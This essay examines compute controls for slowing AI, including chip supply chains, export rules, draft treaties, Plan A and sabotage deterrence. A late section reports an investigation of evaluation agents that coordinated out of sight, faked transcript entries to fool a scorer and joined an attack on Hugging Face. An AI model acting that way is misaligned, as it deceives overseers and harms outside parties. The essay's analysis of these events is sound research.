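# Slowing AI Through Compute Controls: Catastrophic Risk Reduced or Exchanged?

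## Compute controls and the two catastrophes at stake

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Compute controls are rules on who may make, buy, hold or use those chips, and for what purpose. They range from reporting requirements for large projects to a worldwide halt on training more capable systems. The stricter controls appeal mainly to people who expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

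A government that can stop a dangerous training run can also decide who may use advanced AI, because both powers rely on largely the same registers, inspectors and licences. Supporters of strict controls accept some government control over access in order to stop dangerous training runs. Critics think this control over access could become a permanent tyranny, in which case slowing AI would exchange one catastrophe for another.

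### How chips become AI

AI models use compute in two phases, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. In inference, the finished model carries out tasks such as answering a question or writing a program. A training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an estimate of 90 per cent from Amazon's cloud business. The distinction between the phases matters politically because a rule on training binds the tens of organisations that build the largest models, while a rule on inference reaches everybody who uses one.

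The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that period, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and in practice perhaps 30 per cent of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would finish a run of GPT-4's size in about 39 days, for around $100 million at the rental prices of the time. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute in notable training runs doubled roughly every six months. The compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more, so developers kept up the pace mainly by paying for more chips.

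Those chips come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and it had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used in AI, in the figures Sastry and colleagues collected. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of contract production of the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Most finished chips go into large data centres. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business of renting out their computing power. The market shares are several years old, and some will have shifted.

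### Why chips are easier to govern than code

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it.

Large-scale AI can be detected because it requires big facilities and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and by one estimate the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Satellites can find most such buildings, though a determined government could still put one underground or inside another industrial site. A photograph of a data centre also does not show whether its chips are training a model or serving web pages. Finding out requires inspecting how the owner uses the machines, which raises privacy concerns.

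Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot have the same chip's time at once. But anyone can easily copy an algorithm once it is public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is known. An inspector who knows how many H100s a site holds can do the 39-day calculation above and put an upper limit on what the site could have trained. But the inspector can't tell from the chip count how dangerous the resulting model would be. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat human experts at its task after less than 10^23 FLOP of training, under a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Researchers used a single chip and $200 to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights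 anyone could download. Compute controls do little about either sort of case and are better suited to dangers that come from a small number of very large general models.

The concentrated supply chain makes the other three properties far more useful, since a rule that binds Nvidia, TSMC and ASML reaches most of the world's advanced chips. Concentration is also the property most likely to change, because each restriction gives China, and anyone else it targets, another reason to build its own supply chain.

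Another advantage of targeting compute is that few chips would need regulating. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could therefore regulate them closely and leave laptops, phones and games consoles alone. This approach works only while large training runs need data-centre chips and a great deal of compute, and better methods are slowly reducing both needs.

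### From reporting duties to a full halt

Compute controls range from measures that only inform a government to measures that let it decide whether AI development happens at all.

Reporting and customer checks are the least restrictive controls. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, American companies had to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of safety tests. The order also called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who rented that much compute. It did not prohibit any training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

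Export controls let a government decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. Officials can identify a buyer much more easily than they can predict what the buyer will do with the chips, so a ban on sales to a country affects its medical researchers as well as its weapons laboratories.

Chip tracking follows AI chips after they are sold. The simplest form is an international register of each chip's owner and location. A more ambitious version builds the check into the hardware, where a small additional processor holds a digital licence that the regulator must renew periodically. Without renewal, the chip slows down or stops. It is then quite a short step from knowing where a chip is to being able to switch it off. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative, and warn that criminals or a misaligned AI system could hijack a remote off-switch.

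When a state caps training, it begins to decide which AI models may exist. The law could prohibit training runs above a certain number of FLOP. Engineers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody could connect enough of them for a very large run. A more elaborate scheme, similar to the locks on some nuclear weapons, would let a run start only after several parties, such as a regulator and an international body, had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. Sastry and colleagues note that this would stop any one actor from making a reckless decision alone, but would also give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto.

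The strictest control is a full halt, or pause. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have good grounds for thinking they can proceed without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher accept that this could take decades. Before the moratorium, they want states to build what they call an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt whenever the political will exists.

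Stricter compute controls depend on milder ones. No state can enforce a cap on compute without knowing where the chips are, and a chip register that begins as a modest reporting tool is most of what a later government would need to impose much stricter controls. This is why supporters of a halt like the early measures and why some critics oppose them.

### Loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule

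Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Barnett and Scher expect this by default if companies build superintelligence soon, because developers understand little about how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, and if it were more capable than its overseers, it might well succeed. Barnett and Scher think human extinction would be the likely result.

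Permanent authoritarian rule means that one person or a small group rules the world, or much of it, and nobody can remove them from within or from outside. Barnett and Scher also include it among their core risks, as the worst form of what they call lock-in, where the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions. Power concentration is a broader and milder term for the gathering of political, economic or military power in few hands, with or without a formal dictatorship. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour governing AI through compute, warn that the same tools can "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

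An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Loss of control would qualify even if people survived it, because they would no longer be choosing their own future. Authoritarian rule qualifies only if it is permanent and leaves no free society large enough for humanity to recover from. Past dictatorships, including the most murderous, have not met that condition, because rulers died, armies changed sides, economies failed, or foreign powers intervened. More oppressive governments would be bad, but to show that compute controls risk an existential catastrophe, critics also need some reason to think that dictatorships would no longer end in these ways.

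Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control and lock-in under several possible futures. They rate the risk of losing control as low under an international halt, and as high under both light regulation like today's and an American government project that races for dominance. They rate the risk of lock-in as middling under either a halt or light regulation, and as high under the American project. These ratings are the judgements of two people who want a halt, not measurements. Even so, they do not rate the lock-in risk of a halt as low.

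### The rules in December 2026

Most of the controls now in force are export controls meant to hold back rivals. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), attributes the move to the National Security Council's conclusion that such chips would drive progress in AI. Washington tightened the rules in 2023, then loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the best, and in January 2026 officials began considering applications case by case. According to Brookings, the conditions include checks on buyers to prevent military use, a 25 per cent charge, and a limit on sales to China of half the volume sold to American customers.

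Very little of that trade is happening now. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, then restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them to China, but gave no reason.

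Two days later a new American rule closed a gap in the older ones. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a third country, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the rule is meant to stop such remote access from defeating the restrictions on shipment. (Its announcement uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, not AI beyond human ability.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold works out at roughly 760 H200s. Running at 30 per cent of their peak, that many chips would need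 about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of a frontier training run. It also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of worries about smuggling and diversion.

China is drawing up its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the list also includes computing clusters, but that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through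 an online interface. Although the list was only a draft, a duty to register some transfers in advance took effect the day it was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the two governments also decided to begin discussions on AI after President Xi's visit to the United States, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. It reports no agreement to limit chips or training runs.

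None of these measures restricts how large a model an American company may train in America, or a Chinese company in China. No country appears to have a cap on training compute in force, though this is inferred from a lack of reports, not from a survey of every country's law. The closest US proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and allies in the House presented in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*) and create a cabinet department to police the industry. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), companies would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI and would have to give its head complete access to their data centres and digital systems. The head would also decide what counts as advanced,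 and could move the threshold as the technology changed. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

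## What the main proposals would restrict, and how

The Sanders bill would bind only companies under American law. It could not stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence, so people who want to slow AI for fear of losing control of it mostly propose agreements between the United States and China. They differ a lot over whether such an agreement should limit the size of training runs, the abilities of the finished models, the compute that companies spend on research, or the supply of chips. The choice also affects the risk of tyranny, because a two-year slowdown that applies equally to every chip owner gives its enforcers much less power than an indefinite regime in which they decide who may train which model.

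### A treaty to halt large training runs

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It adds detail to the moratorium that Barnett and Scher proposed earlier that year. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

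The draft would have states ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its code and data beforehand, and could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had both approved the run in writing. (The commentary describes this middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article.) Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

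The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is so strict that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. GPT-4 used an estimated twenty times the limit, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times. People could keep using these models, since many have public weights that nobody could recall, but a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would prevent large modifications. A new technical body could allow exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology, and some of these could exceed 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

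To make these limits enforceable, the draft would require any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that, owners would have to get approval and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, often remotely.

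The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to break the ban. In an appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year, well past their proposal's 120-day deadline. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which makes sales records an incomplete guide.

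Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the data centre, they would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use or rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so using slow cables would also make training harder. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

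The draft mostly does not restrict inference on older models. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then. If a model can do a substantial part of AI research by itself, the same reasoning implies that governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors, which would require more invasive measures.

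The treaty would also ban some research, because a fixed limit on FLOP gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^24-FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years, without needing permission. The restricted topics include better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across many small scattered clusters, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and forbid the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research for a specific use, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

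### What happens to a country that cheats

A government that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If doubts remained, an Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services. The draft protects their satellites and other remote sensors from interference.

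If the council found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft's final stage is "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single government could take these actions if it had credible evidence that another country was working towards superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. Except in emergencies, it would have to try milder measures first. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat ended. The other signatories would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

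Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran was much weaker than the countries that attacked it. A strike on Chinese or American data centres would risk nuclear war, whatever the two sides had promised, so the threat of a strike is more believable against smaller countries than against China and the United States, which matter most.

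The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the first superintelligent system. The draft treaty does not include these conditions. Only the Executive Council could amend it, again by consensus, so either power could keep the restrictions in force after the other thought the danger had passed.

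Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", is a looser version of the halt. It appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. In the best form they describe, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would stop making frontier AI more capable, the world would spend several years working out a safe route, and development would then resume. The forecasters take Plan S seriously but do not recommend it. They think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and set off another race.

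### Plan A: a slowdown with a moving ceiling

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is not a forecast. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while China behaves as the project thinks it really would, and cheats if it would benefit.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains how the two governments would bring chips under control. (Alexander wrote some of the scenario but is not listed as an author.) They would start by taking joint charge of new chips, ordering the few designers and factories to supply only licensed customers and sending inspectors to check compliance. They would also search for existing chips, using customer records to trace those outside the big data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 per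 cent of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that auditors from the other country could inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. The authors do not want the slowdown to last for many decades, partly because of what a government could do with the missing 1.5 per cent.

Training would stop while the two sides negotiated. It would resume under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The companies would not release the weights, because a hidden project could build on them and users could strip out the safeguards. The authors expect companies to put less effort into new algorithms if competitors can copy them at once. Most progress would then come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

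The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to publish some of the discoveries that Plan A would force companies to publish. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open research would probably lead somebody to an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, and that limits on data centres would then no longer help. One of the authors replied that restricting what researchers may say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both could be right, because secrecy slows the spread of dangerous ideas but also leaves fewer people able to check what the governments and companies in charge are doing.

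From the early 2030s, the United States and China would allow more capable AI up to a ceiling, which both would raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would still train the models and sell access to them worldwide. Other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth in return for obeying the rules, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Besides controlling chips, the governments would confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all parties monitored, to stop one side from outgrowing and then crushing the other. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander estimates that the chip rules would directly add perhaps a few per cent to the price of AI chips. That estimate doesn't account for any information that monitoring would expose.

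In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Companies would run enormous numbers of these systems inside sealed data centres and put many of them to work on alignment. The plan relies on containment, so nobody would have to trust the systems completely. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

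Supporters of a halt object most strongly to this stage. Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently cautious developer might solve alignment with such systems, but they call the attempt an irresponsible gamble. Any system strong enough to solve the problem may be too dangerous to use. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects humans working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares says Plan A might still produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

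Plan A gives a similar account of the disagreement. It argues that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety. People should prefer Plan A if they think the agreement is fragile and that more capable AI would help and could be used safely. Arms-control history gives some evidence about how long agreements last. There is much less evidence about whether more capable AI would help and could be used safely, since nobody has tried to solve alignment with systems of that ability.

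### How Plan A would punish cheating, and how it would end

Plan A deals with cheating by making each country's chips easy to lose. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would try to seize the other's chips and would destroy its own to prevent their capture. Plan A calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

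Plan A needs some way to threaten data centres with destruction because it involves building a great many of them during the slowdown. If the agreement broke down and those data centres survived, the race would resume with far more compute than before. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, thinks the construction is worthwhile only if fast growth brings large benefits and both the verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. There is also a political difficulty. Mowshowitz quotes one sceptic, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed in Canada because it is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out.

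The slowdown would end when researchers were very confident that the AI systems were aligned, which the authors guess could happen around 2040. Governments would then give AI the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", including nuclear weapons, while humans continued to make ordinary policy. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that if the aligned systems wanted to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them. Somebody would have to certify that the systems were aligned before this transfer of power, and a transfer based on a mistaken or dishonest certificate would be very hard to undo.

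One variant would restrict the supply of chips more than the research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calls it "Plan A*" and estimates that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Governments would keep much of Plan A but limit the supply of chips instead of building many data centres, so much less compute would be available if the agreement failed. But algorithms would continue to improve, though more slowly, and each improvement would make hidden chips more useful to anyone who cheated.

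### Brakes that governments could adjust or release

Some designs would restrict less, or only when needed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay whose author is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, focuses on the compute that companies use for research. A final training run takes only about a tenth of a company's research and development compute, so a cap on individual runs would not restrict most of the work on better algorithms.

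The essay proposes a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies use for research. Below that cap, companies would pay a tax that rose with the amount they used, and a separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The cap is meant for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax for those that grow more gradually. Companies would pay a further tax when they deployed their most capable models, in order to slow job losses. Taxes let the most valuable uses continue, but they restrain companies less as companies become willing to pay more, so a government would need to keep adjusting the rates. It would also need to know how capable each model was and whether a company was using its chips for research or to serve customers.

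This is a milder way to slow algorithms than the research ban in the draft treaty. Scientists could still publish and teach, but they would have fewer chips for testing their ideas. The United States might even do it alone if its lead over China grew large enough. The essay's main argument is for slowing AI during the period when preparation is most useful. During a six-month pause on training, like the one the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 open letter, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and companies could jump ahead when it ended. This build-up is known as an overhang. The author would instead let capabilities rise slowly through that period, and lift the restrictions when further preparation no longer helped much.

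Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a limit on compute that would take effect only in an emergency. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he says he would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that seemed too weak, governments could prepare a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip and, to keep running, would need cryptographic signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would not need the chip.

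The signatures would work for every device or for none, so the signatories could not shut down only a rival's chips. That removes one of the most obvious ways to abuse an off-switch, though each of the three bodies could still veto almost all large-scale AI. The restriction would also fail if someone found a way around the trusted chip.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes standing caps of 10^27 FLOP on training a model and 10^20 operations a second on running one. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's. The cap on running models, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, addresses a danger that training limits miss, because a finished model can do more when it runs on more chips. Governments would write the caps into national law and then into an international agreement. Renewable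 chip licences and limits on connecting chips would help enforce them. Aguirre would block the development of superintelligence at least until people knew how to control it.

### Restraint by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence between rival states. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoiled a training run, and could eventually attack the data centres themselves. Knowing this, no government would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe the great powers are already more or less in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build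 large data centres away from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which would involve tracking the chips.

Deterrence between great powers needs no joint authority over AI, so it is less likely to leave one body controlling everyone's access. But with no agreed limit, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, using intelligence that might be wrong. Fear of attack would give every government a reason to hide its data centres, which would make that intelligence less reliable. A breakthrough in algorithms might not show up in satellite images at all.

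The threat of force is part of the negotiated designs too. Scher and colleagues want to keep chips in a limited number of places, partly to make them easier to attack in a crisis. Mowshowitz describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of the Hendrycks proposal. *AI 2040* also includes a one-sided variant, Plan B, in which the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time. Under an agreement, inspections at least give a suspected country a chance to clear itself before anyone attacks.

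| Design | Severity | Duration | Controlling body | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Very high: no training above 10^24 FLOP without an exemption, and a ban on some research | Unlimited, possibly decades | Executive Council of the United States and China, with a technical body | Trusted alignment methods and controls on misuse; both powers must agree |
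| Plan S | Very high: frontier AI stops improving | Several years or more | The United States and China, by agreement | A safe route that the world has had time to plan |
| Plan A | High: a shared ceiling on capability and audits of nearly all AI chips | About a decade, to 2040 | The United States and China jointly; other countries observe | Great confidence that AI systems are aligned |
| Plan A* | High for chip supply, lower for research | 15 to 30 years, by one supporter's estimate | The same two governments | None specified |
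| Research-compute limits and deployment tax | Adjustable, from a light tax to a hard cap | For as long as extra preparation time is useful | One government, or several by agreement | Further preparation brings little benefit |
| Soft pause (Buterin) | Almost none until used, then a cut of 90 to 99 per cent in compute | One to two years | Three international bodies, each with a veto | All three resume signing |
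| Hardware-backed caps (Aguirre) | Moderate: limits only the largest training runs and deployments | Open-ended | National governments, then an international agreement | People know how to control more powerful systems |
| Sabotage-based deterrence (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | No fixed limit; severe for a country that others decide to attack | For as long as the threats are credible | Each state for itself | None specified |

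## The case that slowing AI lowers the total risk

Most of these designs rest on the same argument about time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, sets it out in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. Companies build AI in stages, and at each stage somebody has to make sure the next systems won't kill or disempower everyone. That work takes time, and a race may not leave enough of it. AI systems might take over most of the safety research and do it much faster than people, but they would still need some time.

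Carlsmith directs the argument at people who accept that AI could destroy humanity but still oppose any serious slowdown. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in cases where humanity can survive only by slowing down.

The argument holds only if survival needs more time than a race allows, and if a real restriction would provide that time without doing more harm in some other way. Carlsmith accepts that his argument establishes neither condition, and his biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. His argument therefore supports preparing the means to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", more than it supports using them at once.

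Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to be the most valuable, since researchers would do the easiest safety work first. He imagines a check at every new level of capability rather than a single pause in which researchers solve the whole problem. Developers would have to show that the next step was safe enough, and an outside body would decide whether to let them take it. Aviation regulators already certify aircraft that they don't build themselves. Carlsmith thinks a company that takes a real chance of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

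### The evidence for loss of control

All this assumes that loss of control is a realistic danger. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) objected that the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved. (Peter Barnett, who proposed a moratorium with Aaron Scher, is a different person.) According to an influential early argument, human values are too complicated for anyone to specify to a machine, so the machine would pursue some disastrous approximation of them. Matthew Barnett countered that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most moral nuances about as well as an ordinary adult.

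He took deception more seriously as a theoretical possibility, since an AI system might behave well in training and pursue other goals later. But he saw no strong reason to expect a system's motives to carry over badly to new situations when its abilities carried over well. He also expected companies to train their products to be kind and patient, because customers would want that.

We now have much more evidence about real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some accidentally received impossible tasks, and one of these agents discovered that it could leave messages for others by creating named folders in a shared store of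 software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents used these folders as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. They could have submitted these and received full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated to get a flag. So they set out to fool the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had actually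 run another. Some 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. This weakens the reassurance that Matthew Barnett drew from GPT-4, because a system can understand what people want and still do something else. The agents showed some of the selflessness he had predicted, but towards each other.

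OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy use by agents knocked out the same software store. The company paused several evaluations, fixed a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store with a clean copy. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within about a day the new agents were leaving each other messages. The repair had closed one route but had not changed the agents' behaviour. That fits the argument that safety work takes longer than a company in a hurry will allow, although METR did not assess how OpenAI decided to restart.

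The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were seeking lasting power. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from June, had found that agents routinely deceived or overstepped their instructions when tasks were hard. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It also judged that agents could not yet hide a large unauthorised operation from a company actively looking for one. Hugging Face was still able to lock the agents out in July, and people fear superintelligence because they might not be able to lock it out.

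The investigation was also narrow. The seven questions OpenAI agreed to did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

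Still, the worry now has some empirical basis. Present systems can cooperate on a large scale against their instructions when they have something to gain. Human extinction would follow from this only if much more capable systems kept behaving this way and hid it better. In June, METR expected rogue operations that were harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months. That is a good reason to want a way to slow AI, but it does not settle how long a slowdown would need to last.

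### A long halt, and an early one

Some people think a few extra years would not be nearly enough. Barnett and Scher compare possible futures, including a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and rate each for the risks of loss of control, lock-in, misuse and war. Only a worldwide halt gets no high rating on any of them. They do not think better defences could make up for a faster race, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. They admit that a halt is difficult to carry out, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

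Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares go further. According to Carlsmith's account of their 2025 book, they doubt that even the smartest people alive could solve alignment, and would use a halt to make people more intelligent first. They answer the objection that the world would never make such an effort by citing the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money to defeat a threat that Yudkowsky and Soares consider no greater than the one from AI.

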